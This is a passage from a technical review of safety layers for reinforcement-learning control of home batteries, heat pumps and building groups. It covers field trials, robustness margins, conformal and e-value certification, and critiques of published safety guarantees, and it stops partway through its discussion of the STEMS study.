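Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, tested OptLayerPolicy, the projection method with a rule-based fallback, on real equipment in Belgium. They built four replicas of a house's electrical circuit, each with its own battery, solar panels and grid meter. Electric heaters drew power in place of household appliances and a car charger, following data recorded from real homes and drivers. Nobody lived in the replicas and the test did not include heating control, so it is evidence about power limits but not about comfort.

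The researchers compared four controllers:

- Fixed rules stored surplus solar power in the battery and charged the car at full power as soon as it arrived.
- MPC planned ahead using electricity prices and forecasts.
- Decision trees chose the battery and car settings from simple questions about the price, time and charge. An optimiser had selected the trees by simulating about a million candidates.
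- A reinforcement learning policy began by imitating the fixed rules and went on learning during the test.

Each controller chose new settings every 15 minutes. The same safety layer checked all four controllers every five seconds and was meant to keep the power exchanged with the grid within 9.2 kW. The batteries and solar panels differed between houses, so the researchers moved each controller to another house every day. Over the 48 days in the results, each controller ran for 12 days in each house.

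| Controller | Measured cost | Simulated cost | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | €208.6 | 593.9 Wh |
| Fixed rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | 408.4 Wh |
| MPC | €172.8 | €157.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision trees | €171.7 | €169.9 | 27.1 Wh |

The learned policy cost about 25% more than the others, which is unsurprising given how little training it had. A simulated MPC with perfect forecasts would have cost only about €138 to €140, so all four controllers had room to improve.

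With an exact model and a safe action always available, the last column would contain only zeros. The learned policy's total is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kW for 36 minutes, which is 22 times the decision trees' total. Both used the same layer, so the difference comes from the actions they proposed. The trees charged the car at lower power and seldom came near the limit. The learned policy sometimes tried to charge the battery and the car at high power at the same time. The fixed rules emptied the battery early, and the test procedure then had to refill it before the daily switch, sometimes while the car was charging. When a layer's model has errors, a policy that relies on the layer more often will also break the limit more often.

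### What caused the overloads

The researchers trace many of the overloads to the batteries' behaviour at low charge. Two of the batteries stopped discharging at 5%, and one of them also lost 500 watts of output at 10%. Another battery could keep discharging below 10%, but if it paused there, it would not discharge again until it had charged above 10%. The researchers found none of these rules in the manufacturers' documentation.

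The layer's equations assumed the battery could discharge to zero. Suppose the appliances use 3.5 kW, the car charges at 7.4 kW and the equations include 2.5 kW from the battery. The predicted grid power is 8.4 kW, so the layer approves these actions. If the real battery has already stopped discharging at 5% charge, the house draws 10.9 kW from the grid. In the experiment, this kind of error made the layer correct too little or not at all.

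Ruddick and colleagues list the remaining causes in order of importance:

1. The heaters that imitated the appliances and the car did not draw exactly the power requested, which caused errors of about 150 to 200 watts.
2. Measurements from different devices were out of step. When a cloud passed or a battery changed its output, the layer could briefly be working with a large error.
3. The equations were slightly inaccurate even in normal operation, usually by 10 to 20 watts. One battery took 35 to 40 seconds to reach a new setting, which caused larger temporary errors.

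The first cause comes mainly from the test equipment, but the other two would occur in a real house too. The layer's solver also crashed in about 0.03% of runs, and the researchers could not determine why.

The most serious failure was a tripped main breaker in one house, which does not appear in the table because the researchers excluded the affected days from the comparison. The layer had limited active power, but a breaker responds to current, which also depends on reactive power, and the test loads drew more reactive power than expected. Later measurements showed that the breaker's 9.2 kVA rating corresponded to only about 8.7 kW of active power, so the layer had been permitting too much active power. The researchers added reactive power to the layer's equations halfway through the experiment.

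A simulation can predict a building's electricity bill accurately and still miss events that break a limit. In this case, simulated and measured costs differed by 1 to 4.5% after the researchers reproduced several software errors in the MPC. But the simulator used the same simple battery equations and advanced in 15-minute steps, so it could not reveal the undocumented cut-offs or the timing errors.

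Before relying on a safety layer, an installer should discharge each battery to its minimum, pause, try to restart it and record how much power it delivers. In this experiment, a charge floor slightly above 10% would have avoided all three undocumented rules, provided the layer also treated a battery at its floor as supplying no power.

### Why a minimum setpoint is not a minimum temperature

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a model predictive controller and a reinforcement learning controller in an occupied house in Indiana. Each ran the heat pump for about a month, in different winters, by sending a temperature setpoint to the thermostat every hour.

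| Controller | Energy saved | Saved after allowing for indoor temperature | Average indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant setpoint | – | – | 19.9 °C |
| MPC | 18.1% | 11.3% | 19.1 °C |
| Reinforcement learning | 20.9% | 8.0% | 18.3 °C |

The savings are uncertain. The learned controller saved 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.4%. The third column suggests that more than half of that saving came from keeping the house cooler. The occupants reported discomfort three times while the learned controller was running. The first report came on its second day, when the house had become cold. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had chosen for that time of day.

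Both controllers had a safety layer that blocked any setpoint below 17 °C. A setpoint is only the thermostat's target temperature, and the layer did not predict or limit the temperature of the house itself. The researchers nonetheless said that the layer ensured the house never reached an unsafe temperature.

The heat pump may be unable to reach the setpoint. Even at full heating, the example room cools towards 15 °C on a −10 °C night, and its heater can hold 17 °C only when it is −8 °C or warmer outside. If the heat pump breaks down or the power fails, the setpoint has no effect.

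The thermostat may also measure a different temperature from the one the controller uses. In Indiana, the controllers used a sensor in the duct that returns air from the rooms, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. Mulayim and colleagues report that the thermostat often stopped the heating too early as a result. A bedroom far from the thermostat could be colder still.

Their description of one cold day illustrates the difference. The learned controller generally kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preference, which was 18 °C at night and 20 °C otherwise. If it also did so at night, the house was then at 16 to 17 °C, even though the layer blocked every setpoint below 17 °C. The 17 °C limit was also below the WHO's minimum of 18 °C.

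To protect a minimum temperature, the layer needs a sensor in the coldest occupied room and a prediction of that room's temperature, so that it can raise the setpoint or switch on backup heating early enough. It must also check that the thermostat has accepted each command. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the learned controller five times, for a total of about seven days. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat, partly because a learning algorithm that records a lost command as executed will train on false data.

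The learned model of the house was also unreliable. Its estimate of the area through which sunlight warms the house became negative, so in the model, sunshine cooled the house. A safety layer using this model would provide too much heat on sunny days, which would keep the house above a minimum temperature but could push it above a maximum.

### Disturbances beyond the assumed range

A guarantee covers only the range of disturbances the designer chose. The layer may still work well outside that range, for instance if an extreme cold spell lasts only an hour.

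In a power cut, the heat pump stops and the layer loses the only action that could keep the room warm. When it is −10 °C outside, the example room cools from 20 to 18 °C in about 1.4 hours. A battery that can supply the house during a power cut would help only briefly. A 10 kWh battery at a charge of 0.20 can run a 2 kW heat pump for half an hour before reaching its floor of 0.10. Discharging it to 0.05 adds another 15 minutes. The designer should decide in advance whether the charge floor still applies during a power cut. The STEMS study also simulates power cuts.

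A heatwave causes a similar problem in a house with weak cooling or none, like the one in Brussels. The layer can switch off flexible appliances there, but it can't remove heat.

New occupants change several assumptions at once. Four more people give off roughly 0.4 kW of heat, enough to make the example room settle 2 °C warmer. They also cook, shower and perhaps charge a car, which raises the load that the layer can't control. Some may need a higher minimum temperature for their health. The landlord or installer should therefore review the limits whenever the occupants change.

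### Moving a policy to another building or climate

Fitting a controller to every house is expensive. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing one of their controllers in another house would take an engineer six to nine days. A single day would cost about as much as a typical home saves on energy in several years. Researchers have therefore tried training a policy once and using it elsewhere without further training.

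Policies seem to transfer better when trained on varied weather. According to *One for Many* (2020), it is easy to move a controller from a climate with a wide temperature range to one with a narrower range, but much harder to do the reverse. Simulations in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) fit this pattern. A policy trained in Beijing beat the default control in other cities. Most policies trained elsewhere also transferred well, but the one from Singapore, where the weather hardly changes over the year, did not.

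Success in a new climate can depend on the equipment as much as on the policy. In *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021), a policy trained on spring and early-summer weather in Rome controlled an office building in simulations of eight other climates. It performed well in Cairo and reduced energy costs by 5.5% in Shanxi and 4.1% in Miami compared with rule-based control. The test lasted only one working week, and the researchers resized the heating and cooling equipment for each climate. The study therefore tested the policy in unfamiliar weather, but not with undersized equipment.

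Performance clearly dropped in other tests. Policies in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) earned less reward on average in environments other than the ones they were trained in. In *From Model-Based to Model-Free* (2022), some test days were hotter than any day in the training data. The learned controllers had abnormally high costs on those days under one demand-response programme, whose requirements were hard to meet in hot weather, but not under time-of-use or real-time electricity prices.

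The Belgian experiment contains a similar example. The decision trees were based on data from January to March but ran from April to June. In one house, they charged the battery from midnight until the afternoon, which may make sense in winter but meant buying unnecessary power in spring. According to a simulation, using the fixed rule for storing solar power instead would have saved €10.5. The mistake raised the house's electricity bill but did not weaken the safety layer.

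Training on many different buildings helps. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on a single simulated zone and another on zones with varied insulation, heat capacity and heat pumps. The second policy cost 8.7% more than the first on the original zone, but 51.4% less on a zone with different properties. An MPC with an exact model of that different zone cost less than either policy.

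In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) trained policies on many simulated houses in Québec and ran them unchanged on 100 others. The policies generally kept temperatures near the target but failed to transfer to a few houses. Policies trained separately for each house were consistent across all 100. A transfer study should report the worst house as well as the average, because a good average can hide failures that matter to anyone managing many homes.

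*ADAPT* (2026) covers larger changes, between Stockholm and Arizona and between summer and winter. It transfers a model that predicts indoor temperatures, and this model performed better than the comparison methods in unfamiliar conditions. According to the paper, earlier transfer methods offer only limited guarantees once the weather, or the heat from people and appliances, falls outside the training range.

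Whether or not the policy changes, the safety layer needs new parameter values for each building. A layer set up for a room with a thermal resistance of 5 K/kW will accept too little heat in a room with 4 K/kW, as in the leaky-window example. Battery capacity, heater output and breaker ratings also differ between buildings. The installer has to measure or estimate these values again before the guarantee can apply to the new building.

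An unfamiliar setting can also expose errors in the safety layer that rarely mattered before. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a safety filter. As the obstacle layouts became less like those in training, the robot's success rate fell from 98.8% to 88.6% and then 61.4%. All the failures were collisions or falls that happened while the filter was running. The filter's guarantee assumes a simplified model of the robot and continuous checking, but the filter acted only ten times a second. Unusual weather might similarly lead a building's policy to propose more unsafe actions, so that any error in the layer's model has more chances to cause a breach.

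### States that only the layer produces

The layer's corrections can also take the building into states that the policy never encountered in training. Suppose a policy trained without a layer has always kept a room near 20 °C, and a predictive safety filter then preheats the room to 22 °C before a cold night. The policy wasn't trained on a room that warm, so it might sensibly reduce the heating, or it might propose full power. The filter still keeps the room within its temperature limits, but the household may pay for heat it doesn't need.

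Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured this effect with a real robot arm. The arm hit an obstacle in every run without a safety filter and in none with it, but with the filter it often failed to finish its task. With one control model, the completion rate fell from 30% to 5% on one task and from 45% to 5% on another. With a second model, it rose from 35% to 40% on the first task and fell from 70% to 40% on the other. There were only 20 runs in each case, so the small increase may be chance. After the models were trained on more varied demonstrations, the arm finished its task in 65% to 90% of runs with the filter on.

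A building policy can get similar variety if the designer trains it with the layer running. Some training episodes should also start in states that corrections produce, such as a preheated room or a battery that the layer has held at its charge floor through an evening of high electricity prices. The designer should repeat these tests after changing a limit. If a new warranty raises the charge floor from 0.10 to 0.20, the layer can enforce it immediately, but a policy trained with the old floor may still rely on energy that is no longer available.

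## Adding a margin for model error and certifying it from data

A robustness margin is extra distance that the safety layer keeps from a limit in case its nominal model is wrong. If the margin is at least as large as the model's error, the guarantee holds for the real building as well as for the model. The margin is hard to size because nobody knows in advance how large the error will be on the coldest night of the winter.

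### The robust condition

Trakas and colleagues subtract a margin $c$ from the predicted value of h in the barrier condition:

$$h(\hat f(x_k,u_k)) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the nominal model, which may differ from the real building. Let $Y_k$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the real h ends up below the predicted one:

$$Y_k = \max\{0,\ h(\hat f(x_k,u_k)) - h(x_{k+1})\}.$$

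If the shortfall is never larger than $c$, then

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge h(\hat f(x_k,u_k)) - Y_k \ge h(\hat f(x_k,u_k)) - c \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

The real building therefore meets the original condition, so the earlier proof of forward invariance applies to it. Errors in the safe direction don't matter, because they leave the system further from the limit than predicted.

Without a margin, the faded battery from the previous section, which holds 8 kWh instead of the assumed 10, ended at a charge of 0.075. That is 0.025 below both the prediction and the limit. With $\gamma=1$ and $c=0.025$, a discharge of $E$ kWh from the same starting charge of 0.20 must satisfy

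$$0.10 - \frac{E}{10} - 0.025 \ge 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le 0.75.$$

The charge then falls to $0.20 - 0.75/8 \approx 0.106$, just above the limit.

The same margin is too small if the battery starts fuller, because the error grows with the energy discharged. At a starting charge of 0.425, the layer would permit a discharge of 3 kWh in an hour, and the real battery would end at 0.05. Covering a full hour at 3 kW requires a margin of 0.075. A layer that checks every minute needs a margin of only 0.00125.

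If the designer knows which parameter is wrong, correcting it is better than adding a margin. With the corrected value of 8 kWh in the equation, the layer permits 0.8 kWh at a charge of 0.20 and protects the battery from every starting charge. A margin is for the errors that remain after such corrections.

### When the margin is too large

A margin also raises the lowest level at which the system can stay. If h doesn't change during a step, the robust condition becomes $\gamma h \ge c$. The system can therefore rest only at a distance of $c/\gamma$ or more from its limit. For a battery with a floor of 0.10, the lowest resting charge is:

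| Margin $c$ | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Below these levels, the layer requires the battery to charge instead of letting it stay idle. Near the upper limit, it similarly requires the battery to discharge, and the two requirements can conflict. With $c=0.075$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a window from 0.10 to 0.90, a battery at 0.50 would have to charge to at least 0.535 to satisfy the lower limit and discharge to at most 0.465 to satisfy the upper limit. The problem is infeasible, even though the battery is in the middle of its window and could safely stay idle.

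Heating has less room for a margin because the heater's power is limited. In the example room, the heater can hold the 20 °C limit down to −5 °C outside. With $\gamma=1$ and a margin of 1 °C, the layer has to hold 21 °C, which the heater can do only down to −4 °C. With $\gamma=0.1$, the same margin would require holding 30 °C. A designer who needs a substantial margin should therefore keep $\gamma$ close to 1.

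### Testing a smaller margin while the layer runs

Trakas and colleagues begin with a large margin, $c_{max}$, that the designer knows to be safe, and look for a smaller one while the system operates. After each step, the layer compares the shortfall with several candidate margins. A candidate's exceedance risk is the probability, given everything known at that moment, that the next shortfall will be larger than that candidate.

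The test tries to reject the hypothesis that this risk is at least $\alpha$ at every step. It keeps a score $E$, which starts at 1 and changes after each step:

$$E_{k+1} = E_k\,[1+\lambda(\alpha - Z_k)].$$

$Z_k$ is 1 if the shortfall exceeded the candidate and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much each observation changes the score. In the paper's example, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so a step without an exceedance multiplies the score by 1.05 and a step with one multiplies it by 0.55.

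If the risk really is 10%, the average multiplier is $0.9\times1.05 + 0.1\times0.55 = 1$, and if the risk is higher, the average is below 1. The score therefore does not grow on average while the hypothesis is true. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the score ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$ the threshold is 20, and 62 steps without an exceedance reach it, since $1.05^{62}\approx 20.6$. One exceedance raises the total to 75 steps.

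Statisticians call such a score an e-value. Its main advantage here is that the layer can check it after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking would increase the chance of a false result. The steps also don't have to be independent, which suits a building because one hour's error resembles the next.

The resulting certificate establishes only that, with 95% confidence, the exceedance risk was below 10% at some moment during the test. That moment is unknown, and the risk may have risen since. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated stock-market losses, in which the risk for one certified margin later rose above $\alpha$ again.

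The layer therefore needs a buffer for increases in risk after a margin is certified. The designer chooses a limit $\alpha_0$ above $\alpha$, and the layer may use the margin only while the possible increase in risk since the test is at most $\alpha_0-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha_0=0.15$, the buffer is 0.05. The layer calculates the possible increase from how far the state and action have moved since the test, plus a term for changes in the disturbances. If the possible increase exceeds the buffer for every certified margin, the layer returns to $c_{max}$.

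This assumes that some action always satisfies the robust condition with $c_{max}$, and that the shortfall never exceeds $c_{max}$. It also assumes that the designer knows a valid bound on how fast the risk can rise. The example room fails the first assumption on a −10 °C night, because at its 20 °C limit no heater setting satisfies the condition even without a margin.

The measurements also have to be accurate. If the battery management system still uses the old capacity, the shortfall appears to be zero at every step. After 62 steps, the test would certify a margin of zero, even if the real charge were below its limit.

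A 10% risk per step is also high for a building. The paper bounds the probability that the system leaves the safe set over a longer period. With $\alpha_0=0.15$ and $\delta=0.05$, this bound reaches 100% 19 steps after the first possible certificate. It is pessimistic because it treats every exceedance as a breach, but with hourly steps it guarantees nothing beyond the first day. Keeping the bound below 10% for a day of hourly steps requires an $\alpha_0$ of about 0.002. A test at that level takes about 1,500 hours, or two months, without an exceedance.

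The evaluation used only simulated wheeled robots, not buildings. In a maze, with $\alpha_0=0.30$ and 200 runs per setting, the exceedance risk never went above 30%. The gain depended on how precisely increases in risk were bounded. Under one setting, the most detailed bound cut the average margin to 52% of $c_{max}$ and shortened the journey from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The crudest bound left the margin at 97% of $c_{max}$, so the test had almost no benefit.

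### What does mild weather reveal about a cold spell?

Sixty-two 15-minute steps take 15.5 hours. A layer could certify a margin using data collected between one mild evening and the following morning, then have to rely on it in colder January weather.

In the room with the leaky window, a margin certified in mild weather fails in cold weather. The room's real thermal resistance is 4 K/kW, but the model uses 5 K/kW. At 10 °C outside, the room ends each hour about 0.12 °C colder than predicted. This error stays within a margin of 0.15 °C for all 62 mild hours in the test, so the test certifies the margin. At −10 °C outside with full heating, the room ends each hour about 0.36 °C colder than predicted, which exceeds the margin every time.

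The buffer should prevent the layer from using the small margin on that night, but only if the designer has supplied a valid bound. Such a bound has to reflect how the model's error grows in cold weather, which the designer didn't know in the first place. Nearly constant errors make this harder. The leaky window causes almost the same error every hour in steady weather, so a drop of a few degrees outside can raise the exceedance risk from almost zero to almost one. A valid bound would then have to be so steep that a small change in the weather would return the layer to $c_{max}$.

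A practical compromise is to collect evidence separately for each range of outdoor temperatures and use $c_{max}$ in any range not yet tested. The designer still has to justify $c_{max}$ for the coldest weather by other means, such as measuring the room's heat loss.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a more widely used way to turn past errors into a margin. The designer collects $n$ errors on data not used to fit the model, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ as the margin. With 99 errors and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 90th smallest. The next error then has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than this margin, whatever the model and the distribution of the errors. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses a margin of this kind in a robust safety condition.

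The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the old errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, stress that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and new cases. If one day in ten is cold and the rest are mild, a margin could cover 99% of errors on mild days but only 9% on cold days and still cover 90% overall.

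Errors in buildings are rarely exchangeable. Shi and Jones point out that forecast errors, unmeasured heat and occupancy often produce disturbances that are not independent and identically distributed. An open window, for instance, affects every hour until someone closes it.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) used seven engineering datasets to test how 12 methods that attach a 95% interval to each prediction perform when conditions change. When the test data resembled the training data, the intervals from conformal methods contained at least 94.6% of the true values in every dataset. In the hardest tests, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always gave an interval fell to between 40% and 75%.

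Two of those tests resemble the problem of a cold spell. One trained the methods on a power plant's output during the coolest three-quarters of hours, then tested them on the hottest quarter. Lawal and colleagues note that no method based on calibration data can guarantee coverage outside the range of those data. The other test used data from an air-quality sensor's first winter. Almost all the winter readings were within the earlier range, but the relation between the readings and the pollution had changed. In a building, checking that the weather is within the range of earlier data would likewise not reveal that a window no longer closes.

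Adding the margin can change the model's errors, because it alters the layer's corrections, which take the building into different states where the model may be less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A variable must stay above zero, and positive actions raise it in the model but lower it in reality. The calibration data come from a controller that always applies a small negative action, so every run is safe. When the designer adds a margin that covers 90% of the errors in those runs, the layer requires a large positive action, and every run breaks the limit.

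Few engineers would accept such a bad model, but milder errors are plausible. Suppose the designer collected the data while a heat pump ran at half power. A layer with a margin might run it at full power, where it may deliver less heat than the model predicts.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address this by recalibrating repeatedly. After each round of runs with the current margin $r_{old}$, they calculate a conformal margin $q$ from the new errors and choose the smallest $r_{new}$ that satisfies

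$$r_{new} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{new}-r_{old}|.$$

The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the model's error can change for each unit of change in the margin. If $r_{old}=0.30$ °C, $q=0.20$ °C and $\kappa=0.2$, the new margin is 0.217 °C, and the 0.017 °C above $q$ covers the effect of changing the margin. The designer has to know or estimate $\kappa$, which can grow exponentially with the length of each run. The method also needs many independent runs with starting states drawn from the same distribution, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not in an occupied house.

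*Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* uses conformal margins in three simulated buildings, with a different kind of guarantee. It calibrates the margins on one week of data from a simple on-off controller. During operation, its controller increases the margin after each comfort violation and reduces it while there are none. If violations continue, it switches to a conservative backup controller.

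The tests covered two weeks around the peak heating day. Without margins, temperatures left the comfort band in 18 to 21% of steps. With margins and a 5% target, this fell to between 4.2 and 4.8%, and energy use rose by 2.8 to 3.7%. The method also regulated violations in an occupied campus building. Its proof assumes that the backup controller can keep violations below the target, but doesn't require exchangeability or accurate calibration. The guarantee limits only the long-run average rate of violations, which is reasonable for a comfort band but not for a minimum of 18 °C in a sick person's home.

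E-values do not require exchangeability or data from before the layer starts, but they do require $c_{max}$ and a bound on later increases in risk. In the maze tests by Trakas and colleagues, which included two conformal methods that adapt during operation, the exceedance risk rose above 30% at least once in 99.5% of runs with one method and 65.5% with the other. Those methods are designed to control only the average frequency of exceedances over time.

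### A certificate for eight heated and cooled zones

Ziadi and colleagues certify the learned policy itself instead of adding a margin to a safety layer. In their EnergyPlus simulation of eight Moroccan zones, the policy chooses heating and cooling setpoints every ten minutes. They claim a safety margin of 2.003 °C for the 20 to 26 °C band.

The argument uses Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much an output can change for each unit of change in an input. Suppose the researchers have recorded many states of the building together with the temperatures that followed ten minutes later. If every possible state is close to a recorded one and the constants are known, the temperatures that follow it can't differ much from the recorded ones. The largest possible difference is the buffer

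$$r = L_z\varepsilon_z + L_{\bar z}\varepsilon_{\bar z} + L_uL_\theta\varepsilon_x + L_w\varepsilon_w,$$

where each $L$ is a Lipschitz constant and each $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance to a recorded point. The published values give:

| Source of difference | Lipschitz constant | Distance | Product (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone temperatures | 34.616 | 0.0107 | 0.370 |
| Other state variables, such as weather and occupancy | 309.970 | 0.00089 | 0.276 |
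| The policy's response | 13.517 × 8.298 | 0.00296 | 0.332 |
| Disturbances | 160.282 | 0.00010 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | 0.994 |

The paper gives 0.997 °C, and rounding in the published constants explains the difference. The band is 6 °C wide, so its centre is 3 °C from either limit, and the "safety margin" is 3 − 0.997 = 2.003 °C. This is how much the buffer could grow before the theorem became unusable. It doesn't mean that the rooms stay two degrees away from their limits.

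Of the five Lipschitz constants, only the policy's is a proven upper bound, calculated from the neural network's weights with a method called LipSDP. The other four are estimates from recorded data. Each is the largest ratio of output change to input change found among pairs of records that differed mainly in one input. A larger ratio may exist between states that nobody recorded.

The estimate of 34.6 for zone temperatures also suggests that the pairs differed in other ways. A room that starts one degree warmer would normally be at most about one degree warmer ten minutes later, unless the equipment switched on in only one case. An estimate that is too high makes the certificate more conservative, but the data can't show whether this one is high enough.

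Such estimates need far more data as the number of variables grows. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) derives a worst-case bound for random samples, in which the probability of missing the true constant by more than a tolerance $\tau$ falls exponentially with $n\tau^{2d-1}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of variables. For a tolerance of 0.1, going from one variable to eight multiplies the required samples by about $10^{14}$, ignoring a constant that also depends on $d$. The state in the Moroccan simulation has 84 variables, but a year of ten-minute steps provides only 52,560 records.

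A more basic problem with the distances is that the theorem requires every possible state to be close to a recorded one, but Ziadi and colleagues measure only how far each recorded state is from its nearest recorded neighbour. They then use the largest of these distances. Suppose the records for one room contain only the temperatures 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C. The largest distance is 0.01 °C, but a room at 22.5 °C is about 1.5 °C from the nearest record. Placing a record within 0.0107 °C of every combination of eight temperatures between 20 and 26 °C would take more than $10^{19}$ records.

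The paper also doesn't show that the recorded next temperatures stayed at least $r$ inside the band, between 20.997 and 25.003 °C, as the theorem requires. Even if they had, the proof would be incomplete. The safe set includes a building with every room at 20 °C, so the theorem requires a record within 0.0107 °C of that state. The next temperatures in that record would have to be at least 20.997 °C, which means the policy would have to warm every room by almost a degree in ten minutes. To be usable, the method would need a much smaller buffer and many short simulations that start close to the limits.

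The researchers certified a policy that they had retrained to favour comfort. An earlier policy left the band in 15.4% of time steps, 67% less often than rule-based control, and used 2.4% less energy. The researchers' conclusion nevertheless gives the 67% reduction and the 2.003 °C margin in the same sentence, as if one policy had achieved both. They acknowledge that the certificate depends on the estimated constants and on the operating conditions in the data. For the retrained policy, the usable evidence is the simulated year, in which all eight zones stayed within 20 to 26 °C under typical local weather and a fixed daily occupancy schedule.

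## Judging a published guarantee: the STEMS study of eight buildings

STEMS combines multi-agent learning with barrier functions to run a group of buildings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues published it in October 2025 and claim mathematical safety guarantees under feasible conditions, meaning whenever a safe action exists. In one version of the paper, they also promise that the system will never break its critical limits, in training or in operation. Yet in their own simulations, STEMS breaks limits 5.6% of the time. If that is a share of hours, it averages about an hour and twenty minutes a day.

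The guarantee and the violations could both be real, because the researchers seem to have counted violations of a limit that the safety layer doesn't enforce. Their published results support this explanation but can't confirm it.

### What the layer enforces

Each building in STEMS has its own policy, which receives information prepared by two neural networks. One combines each building's measurements with those of other buildings, giving more weight to some pairs of buildings than to others. The other, a type of network called a transformer, looks for patterns over time. Both networks affect only what the policies propose.

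The safety layer then checks three limits:

$$SOC_{min} \le SOC_{t+1} \le SOC_{max}, \qquad |e_i| \le P_i^{max}, \qquad \sum_i \max(0,e_i) \le P_{grid}^{max}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the power that building $i$ exchanges with the grid, positive for imports and negative for exports. The limits apply to each battery's charge, each building's power and the group's total imports. These are one-step checks ($\gamma=1$), so the invariance proof covers them if its assumptions hold.

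The group limit does not count exports. If eight buildings each exported 10 kW on a sunny afternoon, they would send 80 kW through a shared transformer, but the layer would calculate a load of zero.

Comfort is only a term in the reward, with a weight of 0.4 compared with 1.0 for cost, and is not one of the three limits.

The layer corrects unsafe proposals by projection. If no action passes the check, the layer applies an emergency action that depends on which limit is at risk. The published algorithm doesn't define these emergency actions, although switching off the heating and stopping a battery would have very different consequences.

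### The reported results

The researchers simulated five residential buildings, two commercial buildings and one mixed-use building in Travis County, Texas. The data are hourly and cover one year, from August 2018 to August 2019. The results are averages over five random seeds. The table compares violation rates under STEMS with those under rule-based control.

| Simulated conditions | Rule-based control | STEMS |
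|---|---|---|
| Full year | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| Heat wave | 42.4% | 9.6% |
| Cold wave | 45.1% | 8.6% |
| Power cuts at any time of year | 41.2% | 8.2% |
| Power cuts in hot weather | 45.3% | 11.3% |
| Power cuts in cold weather | 48.5% | 10.2% |

Over the full year, the violation rate was 15.5% for the best rival method and 20.8% for STEMS without its safety layer. In a separate test on buildings in Vermont, STEMS with the layer had a violation rate of 4.8%.

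STEMS also had 21% lower running costs and 18% lower emissions than rule-based control. Indoor temperatures were outside the 20–26 °C range 13% of the time under both controllers.

None of these violation rates is broken down by limit, and all of them depend on limits that the researchers chose. According to *CityLearn v2*, the simulator has no model of the grid and lets a building draw unlimited power except during a power cut. Exceeding a power limit therefore does not trip a breaker in the simulation, and a stricter limit would produce more violations with the same loads.

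### Could there have been no safe action?

The guarantee doesn't apply when no safe action exists, but that exception probably doesn't explain 490 hours of violations a year. A battery within its charge limits can always stay there by doing nothing, at least in the layer's model. A building can usually reduce its imports by switching off its heat pump and stopping its battery from charging. It has no safe action only when the loads it can't control exceed its power limit by more than its battery can supply. That would happen often only if the researchers had chosen very low power limits.

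Extreme weather doesn't explain the total either. By the paper's definitions, heat waves make up 21.6% of the year and cold waves 3.0%. If the rates in the table are typical of such weather, they contribute

$$0.216\times 9.6\% + 0.030\times 8.6\% \approx 2.3\%$$

to the annual rate of 5.6%. The other three-quarters of the year would still need a violation rate of about 4.3%. This is only a rough estimate, because each weather test lasted just two or three days.

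Zhang and colleagues do use infeasibility to explain the violations during power outages. In a long outage in cold weather, the battery may not hold enough energy to keep the building comfortable. The layer then puts protecting the equipment ahead of comfort. This priority is sensible in a short outage, but in a long one the cold could become dangerous for some occupants.

The explanation fits the simulator, in which a building without grid supply has only its solar panels and stored energy. Such a building imports nothing, so it can't break an import limit. But the violation rate was higher for power cuts in hot weather (11.3%) than in cold weather (10.2%). A shortage of energy for cooling might explain the hot-weather figure, but the researchers' explanation covers only cold weather.

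The power-cut results are also based on little data. The settings give an average of 1.436 cuts a year, each lasting about 5.5 hours, or roughly eight hours in total. Eight hours could raise the violation rate over a whole year by only 0.1 percentage points, so the published rates must describe much shorter periods. If the year-round figure covers only the hours without power, five seeds would provide about 40 such hours per building.

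### Could the layer have checked the wrong numbers?

STEMS checks the group's limit one building at a time. The algorithm doesn't specify which loads it assumes for the other buildings, and the transformer example showed how much that choice matters.

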